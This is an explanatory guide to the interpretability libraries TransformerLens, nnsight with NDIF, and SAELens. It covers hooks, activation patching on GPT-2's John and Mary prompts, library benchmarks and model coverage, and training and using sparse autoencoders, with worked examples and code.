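# Using shared interpretability libraries: TransformerLens, nnsight and SAELens

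## What the libraries do and why researchers are told to reuse them

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs by examining the numbers inside them. Most of this work concerns language models, which take in a text and predict how it continues. TransformerLens, nnsight and SAELens are open-source Python libraries that let researchers load a model, find a particular place inside it, and read or change what the model computes there. Newcomers to the field often hear that they should build on one of these libraries instead of writing their own tools. The advice seems sensible, but some of the claims behind it have much more evidence than others.

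### Activations, the residual stream and hooks

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many interpretability researchers practise on, has twelve layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the vectors using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

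An activation is any intermediate result, either a vector or a larger array of numbers (a tensor), that the model computes between input and output. Activations change with the input text, unlike the model's weights. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones and write the result into the stream for later layers to use.

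A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a point in the model and that can read or change the activation there. The model computes the activation as usual, the hook receives it, and the run continues with whatever the hook returns. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* contains a small example. A hook sets part of one attention head in the first layer to zero, and GPT-2 Small's loss on a sentence, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rises from 3.999 to 5.453. (The explanation beside the code gives the head's number as 7, while the code silences number 8. No library catches that kind of slip.)

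Ordinary software for running models makes this awkward because it normally discards intermediate results once later layers have used them. Keeping them all isn't always possible, since the activations of a large model on a long text can exhaust the computer's memory. PyTorch, the toolkit in which researchers build most of these models, offers hooks, but they act on a layer's inputs and outputs, and researchers often need a value computed partway through the layer. Hooks also stay in place until someone removes them, so a forgotten hook keeps altering later runs. TransformerLens can remove temporary hooks at the end of a run, but if the run crashes halfway, they may remain attached until the user calls `reset_hooks()`.

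Models also use different names for the same parts. The stack of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Meta's LLaMA models, so code that uses one name fails on the other model. Clément Dumas created nnterp, an add-on to nnsight, largely to deal with this.

### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. The TransformerLens notebook demonstrates it with two prompts that open with "After John and Mary went to the store". The clean prompt continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be John. The corrupted prompt continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be Mary. The metric is the logit difference, the logit for John minus the logit for Mary at the last position. A positive value means John is the more likely of the two.

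The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs the corrupted prompt and notes the logit difference. A further run on the corrupted prompt includes a hook that replaces one activation with its stored clean counterpart. The normalised score is

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference. Suppose the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −1 and the patched run 1. The score is then (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so the patch has undone half of the effect of swapping the names. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing and a score of 1 means it restored the clean result. Values outside that range occur when a patch overshoots or pushes the model the wrong way. GPT-2 Small's real figures on these prompts are 4.276 and −2.738, so a patched value of 0.769 would score 0.5.

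The notebook repeats the patch on the residual stream at the start of every layer and at every token position, about two hundred runs in all. In the early layers, only the position of the name just before "gave" matters. The information stays there until attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) move it to the final position, where the model uses it to pick a name.

Predicting parts of this grid beforehand is an easy way to test the code. The prompts differ in a single token, so patching that token's position before the first layer recreates the clean run and must score 1. In GPT-2, the activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so positions before the differing token have the same activations in both runs and must score 0 at every layer.

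The score has limits that no software removes. It measures only what differs between the two prompts, so anything they share, such as the fact that a name should come next, cancels out. It can miss an activation that matters only in combination with another, since patching either one alone may change nothing. If the clean and corrupted values are close, the denominator is tiny and the score means little.

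### From Garcon to TransformerLens

The habit of sharing such tools began at the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described Garcon, the system Anthropic built for its own interpretability research. Researchers usually studied small models with PyTorch hooks in a notebook, but there was no obvious way to use that method on a model that filled several computers. Garcon ran the model on a server, and researchers sent it small functions to attach at named "probe points".

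Anthropic's team came to use Garcon for essentially all of its interpretability work, including on models small enough not to need it. Servers kept common models loaded so that researchers didn't have to wait, and the interface was the same for every model. Elhage and colleagues borrowed a measure from programmers, "time to first plot", for the delay before a new experiment produces any results. The code was only about 1,000 lines, but it depended heavily on Anthropic's existing infrastructure, and outsiders had nothing comparable.

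Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team for independent research. He was frustrated that the open tools were excellent for using or training models but offered very little for looking inside them. TransformerLens takes much of its design from Garcon. It places a hook point around each activation instead of each layer, and its original model class, HookedTransformer, loads every supported model into a common architecture with one set of names. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain the library.

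nnsight, from David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University, extends PyTorch so that researchers can write experiments in ordinary PyTorch syntax. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that these experiments can run either locally or on a remote service. SAELens, which Joseph Bloom maintains with David Chanin, is for training and analysing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SAELens also provides access to SAEs that others have already trained (Bloom and Chanin, 2024, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*).

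### The advice to newcomers

Much of the advice comes from Nanda as well. In his early guidance, when TransformerLens was the only one of these libraries he recommended, he told beginners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with models. He also told them to work through a TransformerLens tutorial until they understood about 80% of the solutions, and to borrow from existing notebooks wherever possible. He warned against spending days or weeks on infrastructure before running anything. He thought good personal tools were worth having, but were best built after a rough version had made clear what they needed to do. He guessed that TransformerLens would be the easiest base for people inventing new techniques.

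By September 2025, Nanda was calling it essential to be proficient in at least one interpretability library. He recommended TransformerLens for models of up to about nine billion parameters, for more complex experiments, and for work on many models at once. He said nnsight performed better and suited larger models because it wraps standard software, but noted that version 3 of TransformerLens, then in an early test release, already worked well with large models. In April, Larson (2026) announced the finished version in *TransformerLens 3.0*, so Nanda's size limit applies to the older design.

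For practice, Nanda sends learners to ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a free online curriculum by Callum McDougall that also runs as a bootcamp of four to five weeks. Some of Nanda's chapter numbers are out of date. *New ARENA material*, from early 2026, announced that the SAE exercises had been split in two, and Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, lists the numbering as of August. The old number for SAEs now leads to exercises on function vectors and steering.

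| Exercises | Nanda's advice, September 2025 | Number then | Number in August 2026 | Main library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers from scratch | Essential | 1.1 | 1.1 | None beyond PyTorch |
| Introduction to mechanistic interpretability | Essential, above all its first three sections | 1.2 | 1.2 | TransformerLens |
| Indirect object identification (the John and Mary task) | Recommended | 1.4.1 | 1.4.1 | TransformerLens |
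| Interpretability with SAEs | Worthwhile, skimming or skipping the first section | 1.3.2 | 1.3.3 | SAELens, with TransformerLens models |
| Function vectors and steering | Not on the list | – | 1.3.2 | nnsight |

The choice of libraries is deliberate. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the introductory exercises also serve as an introduction to TransformerLens, and the function-vector exercises also introduce nnsight. *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders Colab* describes SAE exercises that begin with SAELens and run each SAE alongside its TransformerLens model.

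It is unconfirmed whether ARENA has moved to TransformerLens 3. The announcement of new material came several weeks before that release and does not mention it. A learner can check the line that loads the model. The older, deprecated interface uses `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, and the new one uses `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers`. Exercises that use the older interface should still work, since Larson promises that existing code will run through a compatibility layer.

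### How good is the case for reuse?

People who recommend these libraries expect faster experiments, code that carries over from one model to another, and a lower bar to entry.

The evidence that interpretability libraries speed up research comes from people who built them. Nanda has written that TransformerLens significantly increased his rate of research, and Elhage and colleagues found Garcon very helpful. Their reports are still plausible because the libraries visibly take over some of the work. The patching hook in the notebook has three working lines, and TransformerLens handles the naming, storage and clean-up around it. But no published study seems to have timed researchers on the same experiment with and without a library, or counted their mistakes. Benchmarks of how quickly a library runs a model don't measure the time researchers spend debugging. The time saved may also be shrinking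 as AI systems write more research code.

The claim that code can be carried between models is better supported, since a demonstration is enough to support it. Nanda used identical code to map the induction heads of 40 models. These are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. However, this worked only for models the library supported, and Larson calls adding new ones the biggest pain point of TransformerLens's first two major versions. Each architecture needed its own translation into the common design, any departure from the original could introduce bugs, and support fell behind the models that people wanted to study. Version 3 keeps each model's original code and puts the common interface around it.

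There is good evidence that beginners use the libraries and reach real experiments with them. StefanHex wrote a TransformerLens tutorial on the premise that a weekend is enough to get up to speed with practical work. ARENA had held its bootcamp eight times by August 2026, and its alumni include staff of Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The TransformerLens project page lists eight pieces of research that involved the library, although Nanda is an author of five of them. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many beginners would have reached real experiments anyway.

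Kaieda's account of self-study also suggests that a library removes only some of the obstacles. Most of the difficulties came from tracking tensor shapes, which users still have to do themselves. SAELens failed to install from ARENA's list of required packages, and Kaieda advises checking that each library loads before starting the exercises that need it.

### Learning to do without the library

Nanda's advice contains a tension, since he also wants learners to do by hand what the library would do for them. He says they should code a simple transformer from scratch and understand activation patching, linear probes (simple classifiers that look for a concept in the activations) and a few other core techniques well enough to code them on GPT-2 Small. They can get help from an AI assistant as long as they can explain the core of each technique. He asks them to write code that uses an SAE, but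 not code that trains one.

Researchers can meet both demands by writing the code by hand first and using it to check later work. Someone who has written a patching hook knows which scores must equal 0 or 1, and will notice when a library returns something else. ARENA uses this order for attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another. Students write all the code to build and prune a graph before they use the circuit-tracer library.

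ARENA has nevertheless relaxed its stance on how much code to write by hand. It used to recommend doing the exercises without GitHub's AI coding assistant, because details such as the matrix multiplications inside attention were worth working out for oneself. *New ARENA material* now leans towards letting more people use language models to move faster and complete only the exercises they find worthwhile. Nanda says learners should spend at most a month on the whole introductory stage before starting research.

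## Choosing between TransformerLens, nnsight and NDIF

TransformerLens and nnsight differ mainly in how they treat a model's original code. This difference has shrunk since late 2025, and some advice about choosing between them is now outdated.

### Rebuilding a model or wrapping it

Both libraries load models from Hugging Face Transformers, the standard open-source collection of language model implementations. Each implementation is made of PyTorch modules, units such as a layer or an attention block that take in activations and return new ones.

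HookedTransformer, the original TransformerLens class, is its own implementation of a transformer. It converts a model's weights, such as LLaMA's, to its own layout and runs the model with its own code. The same experiment therefore runs on both LLaMA and GPT-2, but each new architecture took a lot of work to add.

nnsight keeps the Hugging Face model and puts a wrapper around each module that exposes its input and output. This works for any PyTorch network, including image generators and models that users have written themselves. A researcher who needs a value from the middle of a module can use the `.source` feature, which lists the operations in the module's code and gives access to their results.

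The drawback is that users have to deal with each model's own module names and with any changes Hugging Face makes. Dumas (2025) gives an example in *nnterp*. Layers in Llama and Qwen models used to return a tuple whose first item was the activation tensor. Since version 4.54 of Hugging Face Transformers, they have returned the tensor itself, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. `output[0]` used to hold the activations for every prompt in the batch, but now it holds only those for the first prompt. An edit such as `output[0][:] = 0` therefore still works on a single prompt, but on a larger batch it leaves all the other prompts unchanged and raises no error.

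GPT-2's layers have also changed: they return tuples according to NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2, but plain tensors according to the page for version 0.8.4, from November 2026. The Llama patching example in *NNsight and NDIF* also assumes a tuple, so it would now stop with an indexing error, which is better than failing without the user noticing.

### Common names on top of the original code

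TransformerBridge, the new model class in TransformerLens 3, also wraps the Hugging Face model. The function `boot_transformers` loads the model and its tokenizer, the code that splits text into tokens. It then picks an architecture adapter, which maps the model's parts to TransformerLens's standard components, such as the embedding, the attention blocks and the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process every position separately). Finally, it attaches hook points with uniform names, `hook_in` for what enters a component and `hook_out` for what leaves it. In any supported transformer, `blocks.5.hook_in` is the residual stream entering layer 5.

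The bridge can also separate computations that the original code combines. For example, GPT-2 computes each attention head's queries, keys and values in a single operation, and the bridge provides a hook for each. These vectors determine which positions the head attends to and what it copies from them.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` as the name for both the attention output and the residual stream after attention. These differ because the residual stream also includes whatever was in it before attention. Anyone using this hook should check which of the two it returns.

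nnterp does a similar job for nnsight with much less code. Its `StandardizedTransformer` class passes nnsight a dictionary of old and new names, so that GPT-2's `transformer.h` and LLaMA's `model.layers` both become `layers`. The original names keep working. It also has accessors such as `layers_output[5]`, which return the activation tensor whether or not the model's own code packs it in a tuple, and so avoid the bug described above. Users can supply the names themselves for a model that nnterp doesn't recognise.

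Dumas says nnterp covers more than 50 model variants, but gives the number of architecture families as 16 in one place and 21 in another. nnterp gives access to fewer of the activations inside a layer than TransformerBridge does. *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* still lists access to queries, keys and values among the features to add. Attention probabilities are available for most of the tested models, but reading them requires a slower way of computing attention, and the hook may break if Hugging Face renames a variable.

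### The same patch in both libraries

The John and Mary experiment shows how similar the libraries now are in use. This code patches the residual stream at the start of layer 5, at the position of the name just before "gave", in TransformerLens 3:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

clean = "After John and Mary went to the store ..."
corrupted = "After John and Mary went to the store ..."

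model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)

def patch(resid, hook):
    resid[:, -7, :] = cache["blocks.5.hook_in"][:, -7, :]
    return resid

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_in", patch)])
```

The code loads GPT-2 Small, then `run_with_cache` runs the clean prompt and stores its activations in `cache`. It also returns the logits, which the code discards by assigning them to an underscore. The hook function, `patch`, receives the corrupted run's residual stream, a tensor indexed by prompt, position and vector entry. It overwrites the seventh position from the end with the values from the clean run and returns the result. The last statement runs the corrupted prompt with the hook attached at the start of layer 5.

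In nnsight, with the same two prompts:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(clean):
    clean_resid = model.transformer.h[4].output[:, -7].save()

with model.trace(corrupted):
    model.transformer.h[4].output[:, -7] = clean_resid
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

`dispatch=True` loads the weights immediately. In each `with model.trace(...)` block, or trace, nnsight runs the model on the prompt and executes the indented lines during the run. The first trace reads the output of layer 4, which is also the input to layer 5, and `.save()` keeps the value after the run ends. In the second trace, the assignment overwrites that position in the corrupted run, and the last line saves the logits.

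Both versions count positions from the end because TransformerLens may add a start-of-text token, which shifts every position counted from the front. The extra token can also change the logits, so a comparison of the two libraries should use identical tokens. A TransformerLens user can repeat the experiment on LLaMA by changing the model's name and checking the position, since LLaMA splits text differently. An nnsight user also has to replace `transformer.h` with `model.layers`.

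### How nnsight carries out a trace

*NNsight and NDIF* describes the original mechanism, the intervention graph. A model's computation forms a graph in which operations take in values and produce new ones. The user's code becomes a second, smaller graph, and getters and setters connect it to the first. A getter carries a value from the model into the user's code, and a setter carries a value from the user's code into one of the model's operations. In the second trace above, a setter puts the clean vector into the model, and a getter collects the logits.

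An edit can't depend on a value that the model computes later as a result of that edit. For example, a user can't patch layer 4 with layer 8's output from the same run, because that output depends on layer 4. Layer 8's output from an earlier run is allowed, since that value already exists. Formally, if an intervention has a getter from the model's value *v* to the user's operation *a′* and a setter from the user's value *v′* to the model's operation *a*, the combined graph can't contain a path from *a* to *v* or from *v′* to *a′*.

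In the 2024 design, nnsight recorded the user's operations inside the block and ran them only after the block ended, so a user who printed an activation partway through saw a placeholder.

Recent versions of nnsight behave differently. NDIF explains that version 0.6.2 captures the code in the block and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer, then continues with the real tensor. Version 0.8.4 also interleaves the user's code with the model's, so ordinary Python works on actual values.

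This makes nnsight stricter about order. Code for a given prompt must access modules in the order the model runs them, a rule that nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices* treats as critical. Accessing layer 2 after layer 5 raises an `OutOfOrderError`, even if the two reads are unrelated, because the model has already passed layer 2. TransformerLens users can list their hooks in any order, since each hook runs when the model reaches its hook point.

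### Running a trace on NDIF

If the user adds `remote=True` to the call that opens a trace, nnsight sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that hosts large models. Northeastern University developed NDIF with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois (NDIF's *The Fabric*). For remote experiments, the user leaves out `dispatch=True` so that nnsight sets up only an outline of the model locally. A laptop can therefore prepare an experiment on a model with 405 billion parameters.

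NDIF keeps a copy of each hosted model in memory and shares it among users. Anthropic's Garcon let researchers run arbitrary code, so they couldn't safely share a copy and each needed their own. NDIF prevents one user's experiment from affecting another's by blocking direct access to the weights and permitting only approved operations.

In the 2024 system, nnsight sent the prompt and the intervention graph to NDIF, which returned the values that the user had marked with `.save()`. The amount of data returned depends heavily on what the user saves. The residual stream at all 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 1.3 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision, so a thousand tokens take 1.3 gigabytes. Users can instead compute a logit difference inside the trace and download a single number. They can also group several traces into one session, so that one run can use a value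 from an earlier run without the user downloading it and uploading it again.

NDIF is free for researchers, who need to register for an access key. In April 2026, NDIF's *Get Started* listed several sizes of Llama 3.1 and some DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also featured OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older gpt-j-6b and an image generator, and offered to deploy other models on demand, including checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). All the models it named date from 2025 or earlier, so it's worth checking the live list on NDIF's status page before planning to study a newer one. Closed models such as Claude aren't available, since their developers don't release the weights.

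It isn't clear whether researchers outside the United States can use NDIF. NDIF describes all its models as open for public use, but *Remote Execution*, in the documentation for lmprobe (a separate tool that connects to NDIF), says access is limited to users based in the US. Researchers elsewhere should confirm that they have access before planning a project around it.

Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *eDIF*, tested a European counterpart to NDIF at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. They installed NDIF's software on a server with eight GPUs and invited 16 researchers from seven countries to use it for about six weeks. The three main models were GPT-2 Small and two DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which together needed all eight GPUs. Participants rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, although the organisers had picked people who needed this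 kind of computing power. They also ran into slow downloads of activations and occasional interruptions. The study shows that a university can run NDIF's software, but the pilot was too small to show much about how a permanent service would perform.

### Is one library faster?

The most direct comparison is the 2024 benchmark in *NNsight and NDIF*, by nnsight's own developers. They used a computer with four H100 GPUs and timed how long each library took to load a model and then to patch one batch of 32 John and Mary prompts. The times are in seconds.

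| Task and library | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading, TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| Loading, nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Patching, TransformerLens | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| Patching, nnsight | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it was converting the weights to its own format. Patching speeds were almost the same on the two larger models, but TransformerLens took nearly three times as long on GPT-2 XL. nnsight's developers call the patching times comparable and don't discuss this exception.

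These figures don't support a general claim that nnsight is faster. Someone who loads Llama once and then patches 200 batches would spend about 67 seconds on patching with either library, so the 15 seconds nnsight saves in loading would matter little over an afternoon. They would matter more in a job that restarts for every experiment. nnsight's developers advise people with their own hardware to choose mainly by usability, features and fit with existing code.

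The software has also changed since the benchmark. TransformerBridge doesn't change the Hugging Face weights by default, which should remove the likely cause of the slow loading, but Larson gives no timings for version 3. nnsight has also changed how it runs a trace. Nobody can say with confidence which is faster until someone repeats the test on current versions.

NDIF's developers compared remote runs on NDIF with local runs, using a family of models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Sending the experiment added a roughly constant delay, but remote runs were faster from about 3 billion parameters upwards. NDIF also avoids the wait for a model to load, which on local hardware grew almost in proportion to the model's size. The break-even point will be higher for anyone who has to queue behind other users or download many activations.

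### How many models each library covers

TransformerLens 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families at release. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, and TransformerLens later expanded to more than 50 architectures. It supports so many models because each adapter works for every model that shares an architecture, nearly 190 models on average.

TransformerLens may load a model that nobody has tested. Contributors run each new adapter through a suite that compares its outputs with the Hugging Face original, and TransformerLens publishes a table of which models have passed end to end. A researcher should look for the exact model there, because two models with the same architecture can have different settings. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* has one list for TransformerBridge and another for the deprecated HookedTransformer, so the researcher should also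 make sure to use the right one.

Support for state-space models, such as Mamba, is one weakness of TransformerLens. These models carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Larson called the first adapters for them rough proofs of concept. According to the TransformerLens project, the Mamba adapters now reproduce Hugging Face's outputs exactly and have 81 tests of their own, but the main verification suite still excludes them because it assumes a transformer's structure.

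The other gap is support for models too big for one GPU. At 16-bit precision a model needs two bytes per parameter, so the weights alone of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, while an H100 holds about 80. HookedTransformer had an `n_devices` setting for splitting a model across several GPUs, but `boot_transformers` lacks it. In April 2026 Larson hoped to add a replacement within three months, but TransformerLens's migration guide describes it as still being worked out. Users can pass the bridge a Hugging Face model already loaded across several GPUs, but this route needs careful testing before they rely on it.

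nnsight can load far more kinds of model because it needs no adapter, although the user has to work out where everything is. nnterp removes some of that work for the models it covers.

Better coverage of large models would help only if researchers want to study them. To measure how far research lagged behind released models, nnsight's developers recorded the largest model in each of 184 papers cited by a 2024 interpretability review. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%. The median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019–2020 and 10.3 times as large in 2024.

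The survey shows a gap but doesn't establish why it exists. The paper suggests that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason, and its team was building a service to remove those obstacles. Some researchers choose small models on purpose. Nanda writes on the TransformerLens project page that one of the field's attractions is that many important problems need only a small model and a free online notebook. The survey's data end in 2024, before TransformerBridge existed and before NDIF had many users, so they can't show whether either has narrowed the gap.

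### Matching the library to the experiment

For a common transformer that fits on one GPU, both TransformerLens and nnsight work, and the choice should depend on the type of analysis. For larger or more unusual models, nnsight is the better choice.

| What matters | Situation | Start with | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and hardware | Fits on one GPU | TransformerLens 3 or nnsight | Which one offers the activations you need |
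| Size and hardware | Needs several local GPUs | nnsight | That Hugging Face can split the model across them |
| Size and hardware | Too large to run locally | nnsight with NDIF | That NDIF hosts the model and accepts users in your country |
| Architecture | Common transformer | TransformerLens 3 | That the exact model appears as verified |
| Architecture | State-space model, image generator or your own network | nnsight | Module names, and whether outputs are tuples |
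| Analysis | Attention heads, queries, keys and values | TransformerLens 3 | What each hook returns |
| Analysis | The same residual-stream experiment on many models | TransformerLens 3 or nnterp | That the chosen library covers all of them |
| Access | Closed model | None of them | Whether an open model could answer the same question |

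## Using and training sparse autoencoders with SAELens

After reading an activation with TransformerLens or nnsight, a researcher still has to work out what its numbers represent. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because a model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these concepts by learning a dictionary of directions that each represent one concept.

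### What an SAE computes

In the classic design, an encoder turns the activation x into a longer vector f, and a decoder turns f into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction this feature adds to the reconstruction. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, omits the initial subtraction of b_dec, and SAELens makes it optional.

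Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes most entries of f to zero. Training could lower this penalty without making f sparser, by shrinking f and lengthening the columns of W_dec to match. SAELens prevents this by multiplying each entry in the penalty by the length of the corresponding column.

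Suppose x = (4, 5), b_dec = (1, 1), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with b_enc = (−5, −5, −0.5). Subtracting b_dec leaves (3, 4), and multiplying by the encoder gives 3, 4 and 5. Adding b_enc gives −2, −1 and 4.5, so f = (0, 0, 4.5). The reconstruction is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (3.7, 4.6), with a squared error of 0.25. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.9 and the loss is 1.15. The other two features could reconstruct x exactly with f = (3, 4, 0), but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 1.4, so using only the third feature gives a lower loss.

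Researchers usually check two things. L0 is the number of active features, which is 1 here and typically 20 to 200 per token in a real SAE. Reconstruction quality is either the mean squared error or the effect on the model's predictions when x̂ replaces x. Karvonen and colleagues express that effect as

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ its loss with the activation set to zero. With losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, the score is (3.2 − 8.0) / (3.0 − 8.0) = 0.96. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a mediocre SAE can score well, so it's better to report the rise of 0.2 too.

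Good results on both checks don't prove that the features mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using only one feature for each, and still explain nothing.

### From a pretrained SAE to an ablated feature

Most users load an SAE that someone else has trained. This code, adapted from SAELens' *Usage Guide*, uses one from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 2 models:

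```python
import torch
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer
torch.set_grad_enabled(False)

model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing(
    "gemma-2-2b", device="cuda")
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    device="cuda", sae_id="layer_12/width_16k/canonical",
    release="gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical")
name = sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name
print(sae.cfg.metadata.model_name, name)

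tokens = model.to_tokens("The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris")
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
x = cache[name]
f = sae.encode(x)

l0 = (f[:, 1:] > 0).sum(-1).float().mean()
mse = (x - sae.decode(f))[:, 1:].pow(2).mean()
rise = (model.run_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae], return_type="loss")
        - model(tokens, return_type="loss"))

feature = f[0, -1].argmax()
def ablate(acts, hook):
    acts[:, :, feature] = 0
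    return acts

sae.use_error_term = True
logits = model.run_with_hooks_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae],
    fwd_hooks=[(name + ".hook_sae_acts_post", ablate)])
```

The SAE's metadata lists the model and hook point it was trained on, here the residual stream after layer 12. `encode` turns each position's 2,304 numbers into about 16,000 feature strengths. The L0 and error calculations skip the first position because the start-of-text token often has unusually large activations. The loss check includes that position, so a bad reconstruction there can exaggerate the increase in loss. A real check should also average over many texts, since the loss on one sentence is noisy.

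The code then picks the strongest feature at the last position. A researcher can look up its number on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts on which each feature is most active, to find out what it responds to. The last statement sets that feature to zero and returns the model's new logits, so the researcher can compare them with the normal ones.

The setting `use_error_term` adds the reconstruction error, x − x̂, back to the SAE's output. Without it, the logits would change both because of the ablation and because the reconstruction is imperfect. The setting has to be off during the loss check, because otherwise the output is x itself and the loss can't rise.

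### How SAELens connects to models

HookedSAETransformer is HookedTransformer with extra methods for attaching SAEs. It started out in TransformerLens, which dropped it in version 2.0 in favour of SAELens's implementation. TransformerLens will remove HookedTransformer, which HookedSAETransformer depends on, in its next major version.

The successor is `SAETransformerBridge`, which wraps TransformerBridge and has nearly the same methods. Gemma 3 models already need it. In early April 2026, SAELens labelled it beta because TransformerLens 3 was still in beta, and recommended HookedSAETransformer for any model that both could load. TransformerLens 3 came out later that month. SAELens was at version 6.43.0 on 1 May, according to DepScope's package listing, *sae-lens*. For a project that will run for years, the bridge is now the safer choice if the checks above give the same results with both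 classes.

Researchers can also use SAELens without TransformerLens. `encode()` and `decode()` accept ordinary PyTorch tensors, so the activations can come from a Hugging Face hook or an nnsight trace. SAELens's nnsight examples read `output[0]`, which assumes that the layer returns a tuple, whereas the Hugging Face example also handles layers that don't. The nnsight ablation example also leaves out the error term, so the change it produces in the model's output includes the effect of reconstruction error.

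*SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) lists Bloom, Chanin, Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong as maintainers. By January 2026, Chanin was the active developer, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). The library belongs to Decode Research, which also runs Neuronpedia. The organisation relies heavily on SAELens and so has a reason to keep it working.

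### When the activations don't match the SAE

`encode()` will process any tensor of the right width. The first example in SAELens's guide feeds it random numbers and runs without an error. The residual stream has the same width at every layer of a model, so `encode()` also accepts activations from the wrong layer. This is an easy mistake with Hugging Face, whose list of hidden states starts with the embeddings, so index 12 holds the output of layer 11.

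Weight processing causes a similar problem. In models such as GPT-2, one step subtracts each residual-stream vector's mean from its entries. This doesn't change the model's predictions, but it does change the SAE's input. In the small example, x = (4, 5) becomes (−0.5, 0.5). All three features are then inactive, so the reconstruction is b_dec, (1, 1). L0 falls from 1 to 0 and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 2.5. Other mismatches can raise L0 instead.

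Most public SAEs need unprocessed activations, which is why the code above loads the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`. TransformerBridge also leaves the weights unprocessed unless the user turns on compatibility mode. But SAELens's trainer can pass processing options to the model, so some SAEs need processed activations. The training settings saved with an SAE should show which kind it needs.

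A mismatch between a base model and its chat version is harder to spot, because their activations can be so similar that both checks look only slightly worse. The best test is to run the same text through the model the SAE was made for and compare the results. Gemma Scope 2, the collection for Gemma 3, has separate SAEs for base and chat models.

The library itself can also be at fault. In September 2025, SAELens fixed a bug that had converted some older SAEs wrongly on loading.

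### Training an SAE and what it costs

To train an SAE, the user specifies a model, a hook point, a dataset, the number of features and a way to enforce sparsity. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* says that one A100 GPU can train a decent SAE for a real language model in hours. The sample run is much smaller, using about 123 million tokens and a one-layer model. One of the newer designs ideally needs at least 2 billion tokens.

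SAELens now classifies the L1 design described above as a legacy architecture, useful mainly for learning about SAEs. It recommends BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features active across a batch, or JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, so the early features must reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own. They take longer to train and have more settings to tune.

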